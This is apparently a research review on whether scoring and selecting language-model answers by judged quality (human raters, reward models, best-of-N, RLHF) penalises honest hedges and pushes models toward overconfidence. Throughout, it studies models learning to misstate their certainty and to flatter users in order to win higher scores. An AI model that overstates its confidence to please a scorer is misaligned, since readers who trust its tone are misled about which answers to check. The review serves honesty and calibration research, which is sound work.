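# Does selecting answers for judged quality select against honest expressions of uncertainty?

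## What is an honest expression of uncertainty, and where are answers selected for quality?

People now use large language models as everyday sources of fact, but some of what the models produce is wrong. An answer can warn of that risk with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but I think", and the reader can then decide what to check. Most answers, though, go through some kind of selection before they reach a reader. Developers train models on quality scores, and some systems generate several answers to a question and show only the one with the best score. If whoever gives the scores favours answers that sound sure, selection could remove truthful statements of doubt along with the bad answers.

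*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the choice with the capital of Mauritania. A model can state the answer plainly ("It's Nouakchott"), add a strengthener, which raises the certainty of the claim ("I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott"), or add a hedge, which lowers it ("I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott"). Some papers, including Zhou et al.'s, call a hedge a "weakener". All three answers name the right city. A scorer is whoever or whatever rates the answers, such as a human rater, a reward model (a model trained on comparisons to give each answer a numerical score) or an LLM judge (a language model prompted to grade or compare answers). A scorer that has the right answer has little use for the doubt and could reasonably choose the plain statement, while a scorer that doesn't have it must judge mostly by tone.

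Readers treat a plain statement much like a confident one. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people hard questions about capital cities, with only the opening words of a model's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the reply or look the answer up. People relied on replies that opened with an expression of certainty nearly 90% of the time, and on plain statements at almost the same rate. After a hedge, about 90% chose to look the answer up. Deleting a hedge therefore leads readers to take the answer as a confident one.

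### Scoring confidence on ten answers

Nobody can tell from a single answer whether a hedge had the right strength. Calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy, is a property of many answers. If a model is well calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence should be right. Suppose a model answers ten questions. It states 90% confidence on five and gets all five right. It hedges on the other five, stating 40% confidence, and gets two right.

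Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and weights each gap by the group's share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

The 90% group is off by 0.1 and the 40% group by nothing, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. The Brier score skips the grouping. It is the squared difference between stated probability and outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), averaged over the answers. Five answers contribute 0.1² each, two contribute 0.6² and three contribute 0.4², which averages to 0.125. Lower is better on both measures. Here are the same ten answers with other confidences attached:

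| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on five, 40% on five | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| 90% on all ten | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 70% on all ten | 0.00 | 0.21 |

Raising every answer to 90% is roughly what happens when someone deletes the hedges. The facts stay the same, but confidence is now 20 points above accuracy. In the 70% row, the model hedges every answer equally and gets a perfect ECE, but its confidence doesn't help a reader find the three errors. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, make this point by separating calibration from discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones by their confidence. The Brier score does reflect discrimination. It is also a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best score on average by stating the true probability.

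Papers compute ECE in slightly different ways. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses ten bins of equal width by default. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) uses ten bins with equal numbers of answers, and *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) describes squaring the gap within each bin. ECE figures are therefore safer to compare within one paper than across papers.

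### The probability, the number and the words

"The model's confidence" can mean the probability the model assigns to its answer, the number it states when asked, or how certain its wording sounds, and these can differ.

One measure of a model's probability for an answer is its token score, which is based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens, the word-pieces that a model generates. This score depends on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang tested five open models on four question sets, keeping each answer fixed and changing only the preceding text. The average token score was 0.149 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. That change alone reversed whether the token score or the model's stated confidence had the lower expected calibration error (ECE) in 8 of 20 combinations of model and question set.

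The other common way is to ask the same question repeatedly and count how often the answers agree. Meyer and colleagues compared agreement across three extra samples with the number the model had stated, on 99 trivia questions. The stated number had an ECE of 0.048 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.029 for DeepSeek Flash, while agreement had an ECE of 0.144 and 0.064 respectively. The test was small, with eight or nine errors per model, but it showed that a model can repeat a wrong answer consistently. Four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Sonnet's eight came back unchanged in all three extra samples.

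Words are the least precise of the three. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether a model uses words like "likely" consistently, even if it uses them differently from a human. For 13 models and 11 datasets, they computed the average sampling-based confidence behind each hedging phrase. For GPT-5, that average differed from the confidence behind individual sentences by 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and by 0.26 on other datasets. For most models, the order of the phrases by confidence was fairly stable across tasks, but much of that stability came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.86 to 0.39 when Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences.

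Their prompt told models to mark uncertainty. Without such a prompt the signal is fainter still. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, each in a clear version and in one with the key name missing. Hedges appeared on 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. If one picks a right and a wrong answer at random, the wording points to the right one about 56% of the time, where a coin toss would give 50%. (Their coding put "likely" in the same class as plain statements, so it may understate what the wording carries.)

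An honest hedge, then, is one that tracks the probability the model assigns to its own answer. Yona and colleagues call this faithful uncertainty, and *MetaFaith* (2025) turns it into a score. It splits a response into assertions, rates how decisively the response words each one, and compares that with the model's confidence in it:

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|\text{decisiveness}_n - \text{confidence}_n\bigr|$$

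One of its examples is the sentence "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961". Suppose the wording rates 1.0 on the first assertion and 0.5 on the second, while repeated sampling puts the model's confidence at 1.0 and 0.9. The score is then 1 − (0 + 0.4)/2 = 0.8, because "possibly" expresses more doubt than the model has. By this measure, hedging out of habit is as unfaithful as leaving out a needed hedge.

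Honesty in this sense does not guarantee calibration. A model that gives the same wrong answer in every sample can honestly state it without a hedge. A hedge is calibrated only if its strength matches the real chance that the answer is wrong, and an honest hedge does so only as far as the model's own probabilities are accurate. Yona and colleagues argue that honesty is the more attainable goal because it depends only on the model. They also simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate, and found that cutting errors to 5% by declining to answer meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. Hedging would have kept those answers available to the reader.

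### Where a scorer does the selecting

Answers are first selected for quality in human comparisons, where a rater sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of such choices. Asked about South Africa's president, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa "as of my last update" and advised checking recent sources. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer, but this is no evidence that the rater favored caution, because that answer also named a different person and was much longer.

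Developers then fit a reward model to many thousands of these choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula. For a prompt $x$ and answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r$,

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Only the difference between two answers' scores matters. If raters pick the plain version of an answer over the hedged version 60% of the time, a reward model that fits their choices exactly scores the plain version about 0.41 points higher (ln(0.6/0.4)), so a mild preference among raters becomes a fixed penalty for hedging.

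Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model towards answers with high scores, while a penalty keeps it near its starting point. As Liu and colleagues show, the ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\tau}$ and rescales, where $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty. With the 0.41-point gap, the odds of the plain version against the hedged version rise by a factor of 1.5 when $\tau = 1$ and about 7.6 when $\tau = 0.2$. Real training only approximates this solution. Direct preference optimisation aims at the same solution without a separate reward model. It uses the comparisons directly to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. In either method, a language model can supply the comparisons in place of people.

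Selection can also happen after training. In best-of-N selection, a system draws N answers to one prompt and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the model.

Filtering discards low-scored material earlier. In *RubricHub* (2026), several models write candidate answers to each query, a grader scores each against a weighted checklist, and the scores decide which answers become fine-tuning data. The same kind of score later serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, so one scorer's preferences can affect training twice. Other systems filter unfinished answers. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) describes beam search, which extends several partial solutions by one reasoning step, scores them all and keeps only the top few. *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) scores each step sooner, after a fixed number of tokens. These methods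 are for step-by-step reasoning, but if applied to factual questions, early scoring could in principle drop an answer that opens with "I'm not entirely sure, but" before its content appears.

### Two claims that need separate tests

One claim is that scorers mark down a hedge when the answer's content stays fixed. A matched pair can test this, but the PRISM pair cannot. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) write the same answer twice, once after "The answer is" and once after "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". They say a competent, unbiased scorer should rank the plain correct answer first, then the hedged correct one, the hedged wrong one, and the plain wrong one. On this view, a scorer should mark down a hedge only when the answer is right, and a single average over right and wrong answers would hide whether it does.

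The other claim is that selection by such scorers makes output more overconfident than the unselected model's. This does not follow from the markdown.

One reason is that selection never sees matched pairs. It sees whatever the model happens to write. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how far optimising a reward shifts any behaviour. Their subject is the habit of agreeing with users, but the theorem holds for any bounded feature of an answer, hedging included. If a model hedges on a share $p$ of its answers to a prompt, then under light reinforcement learning that share changes by approximately

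$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\tau}\,\bigl(\bar r_{\text{hedged}} - \bar r_{\text{unhedged}}\bigr)$$

where the bars mark the average scores of the hedged and unhedged answers that the starting model actually produces. Best-of-N selection obeys a similar rule, with N setting the pressure. Suppose a hedge costs 0.4 points on matched pairs, but the model's hedged answers also tend to include fuller explanations, worth 0.6 points to the scorer. Hedged answers then lead by 0.2 on average and selection produces more of them, even though the scorer dislikes hedges. The factor $p(1-p)$ matters as well: a model that almost never hedges has almost nothing to lose.

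Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, and selection can change both. If selection raises average confidence from 70% to 80% and accuracy by the same ten points, it has created no overconfidence. In data from Sadi and colleagues, hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so a filter that discarded every hedged answer would cut the overall error rate from about 44% to 40%. The remaining answers would all sound sure, but two in five would still be wrong. That gain depends on dropping whole questions, mostly harder ones. Best-of-N selection has to return something for every question, so it can improve accuracy only where some of the N answers are better than others.

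The word "overconfident" also needs a definition for each kind of selection. Best-of-N can change which answers and wording the system returns, but not the model's probabilities. Training can change the probabilities too, and a model might keep its hedges while its token probabilities become badly inflated, or the reverse. A direct test of the second claim must measure confidence and accuracy on the same questions, with and without selection, and specify whether confidence means a probability, a stated number or a choice of words.

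## Do human raters mark down answers that admit uncertainty?

Reward models learn from people's choices between answers, so they could learn to penalize hedging if people do. Zhou and colleagues looked for such a penalty in four public preference datasets: OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons and "Summarize with Feedback", Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless", and "Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise". They marked each text that contained a hedge or a strengthener, then compared the texts raters chose with those they rejected.

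Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. When raters compared a hedged text with a plain one, they chose the hedged text 9% less often. When they compared a hedged text with one that expressed certainty, they chose the hedged text 8% less often.

These figures point to a bias against hedging rather than a preference for certainty. Texts with hedges such as "I'm not sure" did slightly worse than plain texts, but raters also chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with strengtheners such as "I'm certain". If raters preferred certainty for its own sake, the strengthened texts would have come first. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%).

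The loss is small. Each comparison has one chosen and one rejected text, so indifferent raters would choose 50% of hedged texts, and the counts imply that raters chose about 47%. At most one comparison in ten contained a hedge. "9% less often" could mean a split of 45.5% to 54.5%, or that hedged texts won 9% fewer comparisons than unhedged ones. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that fits the choices exactly would score hedged texts 0.18 points lower on the first reading and 0.09 on the second, compared with 0.41 for the 60–40 split in the earlier example.

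### Hedged answers may also be worse answers

A count like this can't separate the effect of a hedge from the quality of the answer that contains it. When Zhou and colleagues gave nine models four-option exam questions, answers with hedges were right 32% of the time and answers with strengtheners 53%. A hypothetical rater could ignore tone, always pick a right answer over a wrong one, and otherwise flip a coin. Given one hedged and one strengthened answer with those accuracies, this rater would pick the strengthened one 60.5% of the time and the hedged one 39.5%. That gap is 21 points, compared with the 8% in the preference data. With the error rates that Sadi and colleagues found for hedged and unhedged answers, the gap would be 24 points.

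Accuracy alone could therefore account for the whole effect. But it may not, because exam questions aren't preference data and raters often can't tell which answer is right.

The published figures also seem inconsistent. Plain texts beat strengthened ones by 9%, and strengthened texts beat hedged ones by 8%. If these are percentage points, and if choices depended only on tone and followed the Bradley–Terry formula, plain texts should beat hedged ones by about 17 points, but they beat them by only 9. The texts in the three kinds of comparison probably differed in more than tone.

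Counts of this kind can suggest the opposite of the true effect. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), answers with technical jargon beat answers without it 54.4% of the time, which suggests that raters mildly preferred jargon. But when people chose between versions of the same answer that a language model had written with and without jargon, they picked the jargon version only 20.9% of the time. The training answers with jargon presumably also had other features that raters valued. The penalty on hedges could be misleading in the same way, and the true effect of a hedge could be larger or smaller than the counts suggest.

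The five features that Bharadwaj and colleagues studied included vagueness but not hedging. They defined vagueness as making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. Their example of a vague answer, which says exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being", contains no hedge. Three of the authors judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions needed expert knowledge, so we can't learn from their judgements how ordinary raters treat an admission of doubt.

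### More recent votes

Newer preference data give a less uniform picture. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, had a language model mark which of two answers showed more of a given trait, for 40 traits, and compared the marks with people's choices. Their measure is

$$\text{strength} = (2a - 1) \times \text{relevance}$$

where $a$ is the share of marked pairs in which people chose the answer with more of the trait, and relevance is the share of all pairs to which the trait applied. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard built on crowd-sourced votes, "acknowledges own limitations or uncertainty more" had a strength of −0.05 and a relevance of 0.27. Solving for $a$ gives 0.41, so the answer that admitted more doubt won about 41% of the time.

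The same calculation gives about 49% on PRISM, the dataset with the question about South Africa's president, and 54% on MultiPref, which has both expert and non-expert raters. Rounding in the published scores can move these figures by a point or two. Only the Arena voters clearly disliked admissions of doubt, but the more confident answer won 61% to 64% of the time on all three datasets.

This doesn't contradict the finding that strengtheners bring no advantage. A plain answer can be the more confident of two simply because the other one hedges. The labels are also rough. The doubt trait covers admitted limitations as well as hedges, and Arena voters tended to reject refusals and avoidant answers, which often contain both. The labelling model tended to mark the same answer as more confident and more factually correct, so its labels don't fully separate confidence from accuracy. When two people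 labelled a sample by hand, they agreed on which answer was more confident only 67% of the time, even where both thought the trait applied.

One result leans the other way. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) searched for features of answers on which people and language models disagree. Human voters were less likely to choose answers that stressed concrete structures and measurable processes over flexibility or "embracing uncertainty", while three LLM judges favoured such answers. But this feature describes the outlook an answer recommends more than how confident it sounds, since an answer can advise embracing uncertainty in a very confident tone.

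### Changing the tone on purpose

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) deliberately changed the tone of news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by five models. The prompts sometimes included an instruction that raters couldn't see, such as to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Separate groups of crowdworkers rated each text's quality, marked its errors and rated its assertiveness.

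An instruction like that can change how many errors a text contains, so the three authors checked 300 of the texts themselves. This is the share of texts with a factual error, leaving out refusals:

| Hidden instruction | According to crowdworkers | According to the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the most errors in the cautious texts, where the authors found the fewest. They reported errors at a little over half the authors' rate in cautious texts and at less than a tenth of the authors' rate in assertive texts.

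The authors' column is based on about 60 texts per instruction, so the difference between 12.5% and 20.3% is roughly five texts. This is weak evidence that cautious models make fewer mistakes, and Hosking and colleagues noticed that the cautious texts were often shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The shortfall on assertive texts is harder to attribute to chance because it is about 13 texts in 60.

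Crowdworkers also gave the cautious texts the lowest quality ratings, and across all texts the correlation between assertiveness and quality was 0.68. But the cautious instruction changed more than the tone, which weakens the evidence about hedging. Refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model given this instruction replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained ordinary gin instead. Raters could mark that answer down without disliking hedges. Raters may also perceive an answer as more assertive because they think it is good.

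In a separate experiment in the same paper, Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers mark ten types of error and another group give overall scores, then estimated how much each error lowered the score. Refusing to answer had the largest effect, and factual errors had a much smaller one. A rater could easily take an honest "I don't know" for a refusal, so scores like these would probably favour a confident mistake over an abstention.

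### Confidence as a sign of competence

A familiar psychological explanation for why people trust the assertive texts more is that listeners take confidence as a sign of competence until they learn that the speaker was wrong. Hosking and colleagues based their own prediction on research showing that a speaker's style and tone bias listeners' judgements of intelligence and trustworthiness.

If the explanation is right, preference data record people's judgments while they are still credulous, because raters usually compare two answers without finding out which one was correct.

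Zhou and colleagues did give people feedback, after every round of a trivia game with 25 players per version. In one version, a fictional assistant attached strengtheners to five wrong answers during the first 20 rounds, then worded its answers accurately for the remaining 30. In the early rounds, players still accepted confident wrong answers 73% of the time, so a few mistakes weren't enough to break the habit. But false confidence did more lasting damage than false doubt. In the later, accurate rounds, these players averaged 86%, while players whose assistant had begun by hedging on right answers averaged 98%. A rater who never gets feedback has no reason to count that damage against an answer.

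### Raters who can check

The crowdworkers who reported so few errors in assertive texts had been told to use Wikipedia or Google to look for inaccuracies, so telling raters to check facts doesn't seem to be enough. Checking takes effort, and perhaps raters see less reason to do it when a text sounds sure.

Expertise reduces raters' preference for confident answers a little at most. In MultiPref, two experts and two non-experts judged each pair of answers. Findeis and colleagues found that both groups favoured more confident statements, and that experts had similar but somewhat weaker preferences overall. Nobody recorded which experts checked the facts, so this comparison tests the effect of background knowledge more than the effect of checking.

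The effect is much clearer when people can see the truth. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people read the history of a puzzle game up to a worker's message about placing a piece. They rated how correct the move seemed, from 0 to 100, and decided whether to accept it. Each group saw a different kind of message, and one group could also see the board.

| What participants saw | Average rating | Wrong moves accepted |
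|---|---|---|
| Generic message | 77.6 | 78.3% |
| Detailed message | 67.3 | 57.1% |
| Hedges on wrong moves only | 56.1 | 36.4% |
| Hedges where the model was uncertain | 61.5 | 50.2% |
| Visible board | 53.7 | 30.1% |

People accepted far fewer wrong moves when they could see the board. Hedges on wrong moves produced most of the same reduction among those who couldn't see it.

Of these studies, this one also comes closest to testing whether people value calibrated answers. The hedges lowered the average rating by 11 points compared with detailed messages, but the drop came from the wrong moves. People accepted correct moves about as often with the hedges as without them, so the lower average doesn't show a bias against hedging. Marking down the hedged messages was good judgement in this setting. But people were judging whether the moves were correct, and they might still prefer to receive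 a message without the hedge.

The researchers knew the right answer when they placed those hedges, which no deployed model does. When they placed hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, some correct moves were hedged too. People still rated the hedged messages lower than unhedged ones, but they were worse at telling right moves from wrong.

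## Do reward models prefer confident answers?

To test whether reward models prefer confident answers, researchers can keep an answer's facts the same, change only how sure it sounds, and compare the scores. Three groups have done this, one with stock phrases, one with confidence scores and one with a hedge in front of a complete answer. Nearly all the reward models they tested usually scored the less confident version lower, even when the answer was bad. But most of the evidence comes from one-sentence answers or artificial confidence labels.

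### Stock phrases

Zhou and colleagues tested a reward model that the open-source project OpenAssistant built on the language model DeBERTa. The question was always "What is the capital of X?", and the reply was only an opening, such as "I think it's". They used 30 openings that language models often write and averaged the scores over 183 question–reply pairs. Plain openings scored 4.03, strengthened ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

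If the Bradley–Terry formula applies to these scores, the plain opening would beat the hedged one more than 99% of the time and the strengthened one 96% of the time. This looks more like a preference for plain statements than the bias towards certainty that Zhou and colleagues describe, because the strengthened openings scored closer to the hedged ones than to the plain ones. People had relied on plain and strengthened openings about equally.

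It's hard to know what these scores mean for real answers, because the replies didn't name a city. Some of the hedges Zhou and colleagues collected from language models, such as "I can't answer this question with certainty", also sound like the start of a refusal. A reward model might score that phrase alone very low and still give a good score to a hedged answer that names the right capital.

### Confidence scores on identical answers

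Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, used complete answers. They started from RewardBench, a benchmark of about 3,000 pairs of answers, one better than the other, and added a line such as "Confidence: 8" to the end of each answer. High scores were random whole numbers from 7 to 10, and low scores were from 0 to 3. An instruction before the question asked for a confidence score and explained the scale.

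On the original pairs, a reward model called ArmoRM picked the better answer 92% of the time. With confidence scores added, and leaving out ties, its choices were as follows:

| Comparison | With the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer: high score beats low score | 97% | 61% |
| Worse answer: high score beats low score | 87% | 53% |
| Better answer with low score beats worse answer with high score | 41% | 89% |

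The first row is no cause for concern, since a good answer deserves high confidence. The second row shows the bias, because the two answers are identical and poor, yet the one with high stated confidence usually wins. In the third row, the stated confidence was enough to overturn the quality difference in about half of the pairs.

Most of this effect depends on the instruction. Without it, the confidence score barely changed which of two different answers ArmoRM picked. Perhaps the reward model treats a number that nobody asked for as stray text. Leng and colleagues found the same pattern across 15 reward models, including some chat models whose training lets them also serve as reward models. With the instruction, all 15 preferred high scores on the worse answers, in 55% to 94% of pairs. Without it, 13 of the 15 still did, mostly by smaller margins.

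This may not be a penalty on honest doubt, for two reasons. The worse of two RewardBench answers isn't necessarily wrong, so high confidence in it isn't always a mistake. And "Confidence: 0" is much stronger than an ordinary hedge, since it is close to an instruction to ignore the answer. Leng and colleagues suspect that the bias explains why models become overconfident during training, and they designed two training methods to counter it, but the preference counts alone can't show what training does.

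### A hedge in front of a complete answer

The audit by Fein and colleagues comes closest to testing an ordinary hedge. They scored each answer with and without the opening "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The questions came from four benchmarks, with about 27,000 test items in all:

- GSM8K-MC has grade-school maths problems with answer options.
- MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 academic and professional subjects.
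- BigBench is a varied collection, from which they took 18 multiple-choice tasks.
- PlausibleQA has factual questions, for which they kept the three most plausible wrong answers.

Three of the five reward models came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, whose models are trained with the same method from different base models. A fourth came from the Allen Institute for AI. These four were at or near the top of a leading reward-model benchmark. The fifth was the DeBERTa model that Zhou and colleagues had probed.

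As noted earlier, the scores $r$ of a competent, unbiased reward model should follow this order:

$$r(\text{right}) \ge r(\text{right, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong})$$

A reward model that marks down every hedge gets the first step right and the last step wrong. The last step is therefore the most revealing. This is how often each model scored the hedged wrong answer above the plain wrong one:

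| Reward model | GSM8K-MC | MMLU | BigBench | PlausibleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.7% | 2.4% | 10.0% | 8.3% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 3.3% | 6.1% | 16.8% | 23.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 1.8% | 2.9% | 10.3% | 6.0% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 5.6% | 28.3% | 8.5% | 62.6% |
| DeBERTa | 26.7% | 37.6% | 38.9% | 31.2% |

On the maths problems, the four newer models almost always scored a wrong answer higher without a warning than with one. The old DeBERTa model, which gave hedged phrases such low scores in the earlier probe, had the weakest preference for answers without a warning on three of the four benchmarks.

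The Allen Institute model's 62.6% on PlausibleQA is the one clear exception, and it seems to reflect some real sensitivity to doubt. Fein and colleagues compared the plain and hedged versions of each right answer. On PlausibleQA, this model scored the plain version higher 84.6% of the time when it had ranked the right answer first, but only 23.5% of the time when it had ranked a wrong answer higher. It favored the hedge mostly on right answers that it had ranked below a wrong one, as a good scorer with limited knowledge should.

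The same model showed no such sensitivity on the maths problems, where it preferred the plain version more than 99% of the time in both cases. This may be because a hedge sounds odd after arithmetic, which people expect an assistant to check, but the audit doesn't test this explanation.

Training seems to matter a lot. The Allen Institute model and one of the Skywork models both use Llama 3.1 8B as their base, but on PlausibleQA the Allen Institute model preferred the hedged wrong answer 62.6% of the time and the Skywork model 8.3%. The other Skywork model with 8 billion parameters, which has a different base but the same training method, was closer to the first Skywork model, at 23.9%. With so few models this is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that the penalty for hedging comes largely from the preference data or the training method.

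### How big is the penalty?

We can tell from a figure like 0.7% which version wins, but very little about the size of the penalty, because the comparison depends only on which score is higher. If a reward model deducted 0.01 points for every hedge, the plain version of an otherwise identical answer would win every time, but the deduction would hardly ever affect a choice between two different answers.

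To find out whether the penalty is large enough to matter, one has to set it against something else the reward model cares about. Fein and colleagues did this by comparing a right answer with a plain wrong one, first without a hedge on the right answer and then with it. Averaged over the four benchmarks, these are the shares of comparisons that the right answer won (the first column is the sum of the other two):

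| Reward model | Right answer plain | Right answer hedged | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 72.8% | 45.7% | 27.1 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 76.2% | 53.1% | 23.1 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 58.7% | 28.1% | 30.6 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 74.7% | 52.1% | 22.6 |
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 40.1% | 9.4 |

The average drop is 22.6 percentage points. For each of the newer models, adding the hedge reversed at least 30% of the comparisons that the model had got right. When the right answer was hedged, none of the five models did much better than chance, and three did worse than chance. The Llama-based Skywork model did even worse on maths, where it scored a hedged right answer above a plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

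So the penalty is often larger than the credit these models give for being right, partly because that credit is small. These benchmarks are hard for reward models, and when a model scores two answers almost equally, even a modest deduction decides which one it picks. The penalty might overturn far fewer choices on easier questions.

Fein and colleagues also ran a version of the confidence-score test with the words "low", "medium" and "high", because they had found that some reward models favor particular numbers. For each right answer, they recorded which label the reward model scored highest. They then checked whether these labels were higher on questions where the model had ranked the right answer first. The rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, ranged from 0.001 for DeBERTa to 0.35 for the Llama-based Skywork model.

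That Skywork model gave the spoken-style hedge one of the largest penalties, yet its choice of label tracked its own accuracy best. Both results can hold because a reward model can favour high confidence on nearly every question and still favour it a little less on those it gets wrong. A test with one kind of confidence signal may therefore not predict how a reward model treats another.

### Longer answers

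Every hedge in the audit was the same seven words in front of a one-sentence answer. In ordinary use, a model might write five paragraphs about a treaty and express doubt only about the year. The reward model still gives the whole text a single score. The deduction for the hedge could be the same as for a short answer, or it could be smaller because the hedge is a small part of the text. None of these three studies measured how adding a hedge to a long answer changes its score.

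Fein and colleagues also used the same phrase on every answer, however likely the answer was to be right. A calibrated hedge on an answer with a 90% chance of being right would be something like "almost certainly", while a hedge on a guess would express much less confidence. Their results therefore can't show whether reward models treat calibrated hedges better than miscalibrated ones.

Multiple-choice questions limit the evidence further, because each has one correct option and the reward model only has to recognise it. But when historians disagree about the cause of a war, an answer that admits the disagreement is more accurate than one that names a single cause. A reward model could mark down "I'm not entirely sure" in front of a multiple-choice answer and still reward an answer that admits experts disagree.

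Length could explain a little of the penalty, since the hedged version is seven words longer. In a separate test on maths answers, Fein and colleagues found that the four newer models often penalised wordy solutions. But the model with the biggest length penalty, from the Allen Institute, had the smallest hedge penalty of the four, so length is unlikely to be the main cause. Adding seven neutral words to the plain answer would be a simple check.

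Longer text provides some indirect evidence. Fein and colleagues removed the hedging signal from a reward model's internal representation, which changed the winner in 257 RewardBench 2 comparisons. In those comparisons, the original winners expressed less uncertainty than the new ones (2.4 against 3.3 on a ten-point scale, as rated by GPT-5.1). This suggests that the signal from the short templates also affects some choices between normal answers. But the answers in those pairs differed in many other ways, so the result doesn't show how much hedging alone lowers an answer's score.

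Reward models sometimes favor less definite answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models on pairs of answers to scientific questions, one specific and one vague. The reward models chose the vague answer far more often than people did, and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements may escape criticism in training data because they're harder to prove wrong. A model trained to score well with such a reward model may have a bad incentive, because "the treaty dates from the early modern period" could score better than "I think it was 1648, but I'm not sure", although the second tells the reader more.

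*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) studied five more reward models and treated confidence and hedging as separate attributes. The corrections that helped most varied across reward models and datasets, so the 22.6-point average is not a reliable estimate for a reward model that nobody has tested.

### How a small bias among raters could become a large penalty

Human raters chose about 47% of the hedged texts in the four datasets that Zhou and colleagues examined, which were also the training data for the DeBERTa reward model. A model that fit those choices exactly would score hedged texts between 0.09 and 0.18 points lower than plain ones. In the stock-phrase probe, the DeBERTa model scored hedged openings 5.9 points lower than plain ones, a gap more than thirty times as large. But the raters judged full texts and the model scored sentence openings, so the ratio doesn't measure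 how much the model amplified the raters' preference.

Fitting a reward model to raters' preferences doesn't by itself make a bias bigger. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives the example of a systematic shift among raters that moves the preference for one answer from 50% to 53%. A reward model that fit these preferences exactly would score that answer about 0.12 points higher than the other, which only reproduces the shift. More data wouldn't average the bias out, because the raters lean the same way each time.

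Even so, a reward model that faithfully copies human preferences can look much more extreme than the raters it learned from. Human choices vary, so a slight dislike of hedges produces a 53–47 split. A reward model's scores don't vary in that way, so if it has learned to deduct a steady 0.12 points for hedging, it will score the plain version higher in every matched pair. This alone may explain part of the gap between the raters' 47% and the audit's 0.7%.

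This can't explain the drop in accuracy, because accuracy falls only when the deduction is big enough to outweigh a right answer. A deduction that large could arise in at least two ways.

An overall average can hide a few very strong reactions. Shapira and colleagues show that the learned bias toward agreeing with users depends on the score differences needed to explain raters' choices in each pair of answers, and that a few heavy losses can outweigh many narrow wins. The same arithmetic applies to hedging. Suppose a prompt has ten pairs of answers, each with one hedged and one plain. Raters choose the hedged answer 52% of the time in nine pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the hedge sounds like a refusal. Hedged answers win 46.9% of the votes overall, which would suggest a penalty of 0.12 points if all the pairs were alike. The average penalty across the ten pairs is 0.39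 points, about three times as much.

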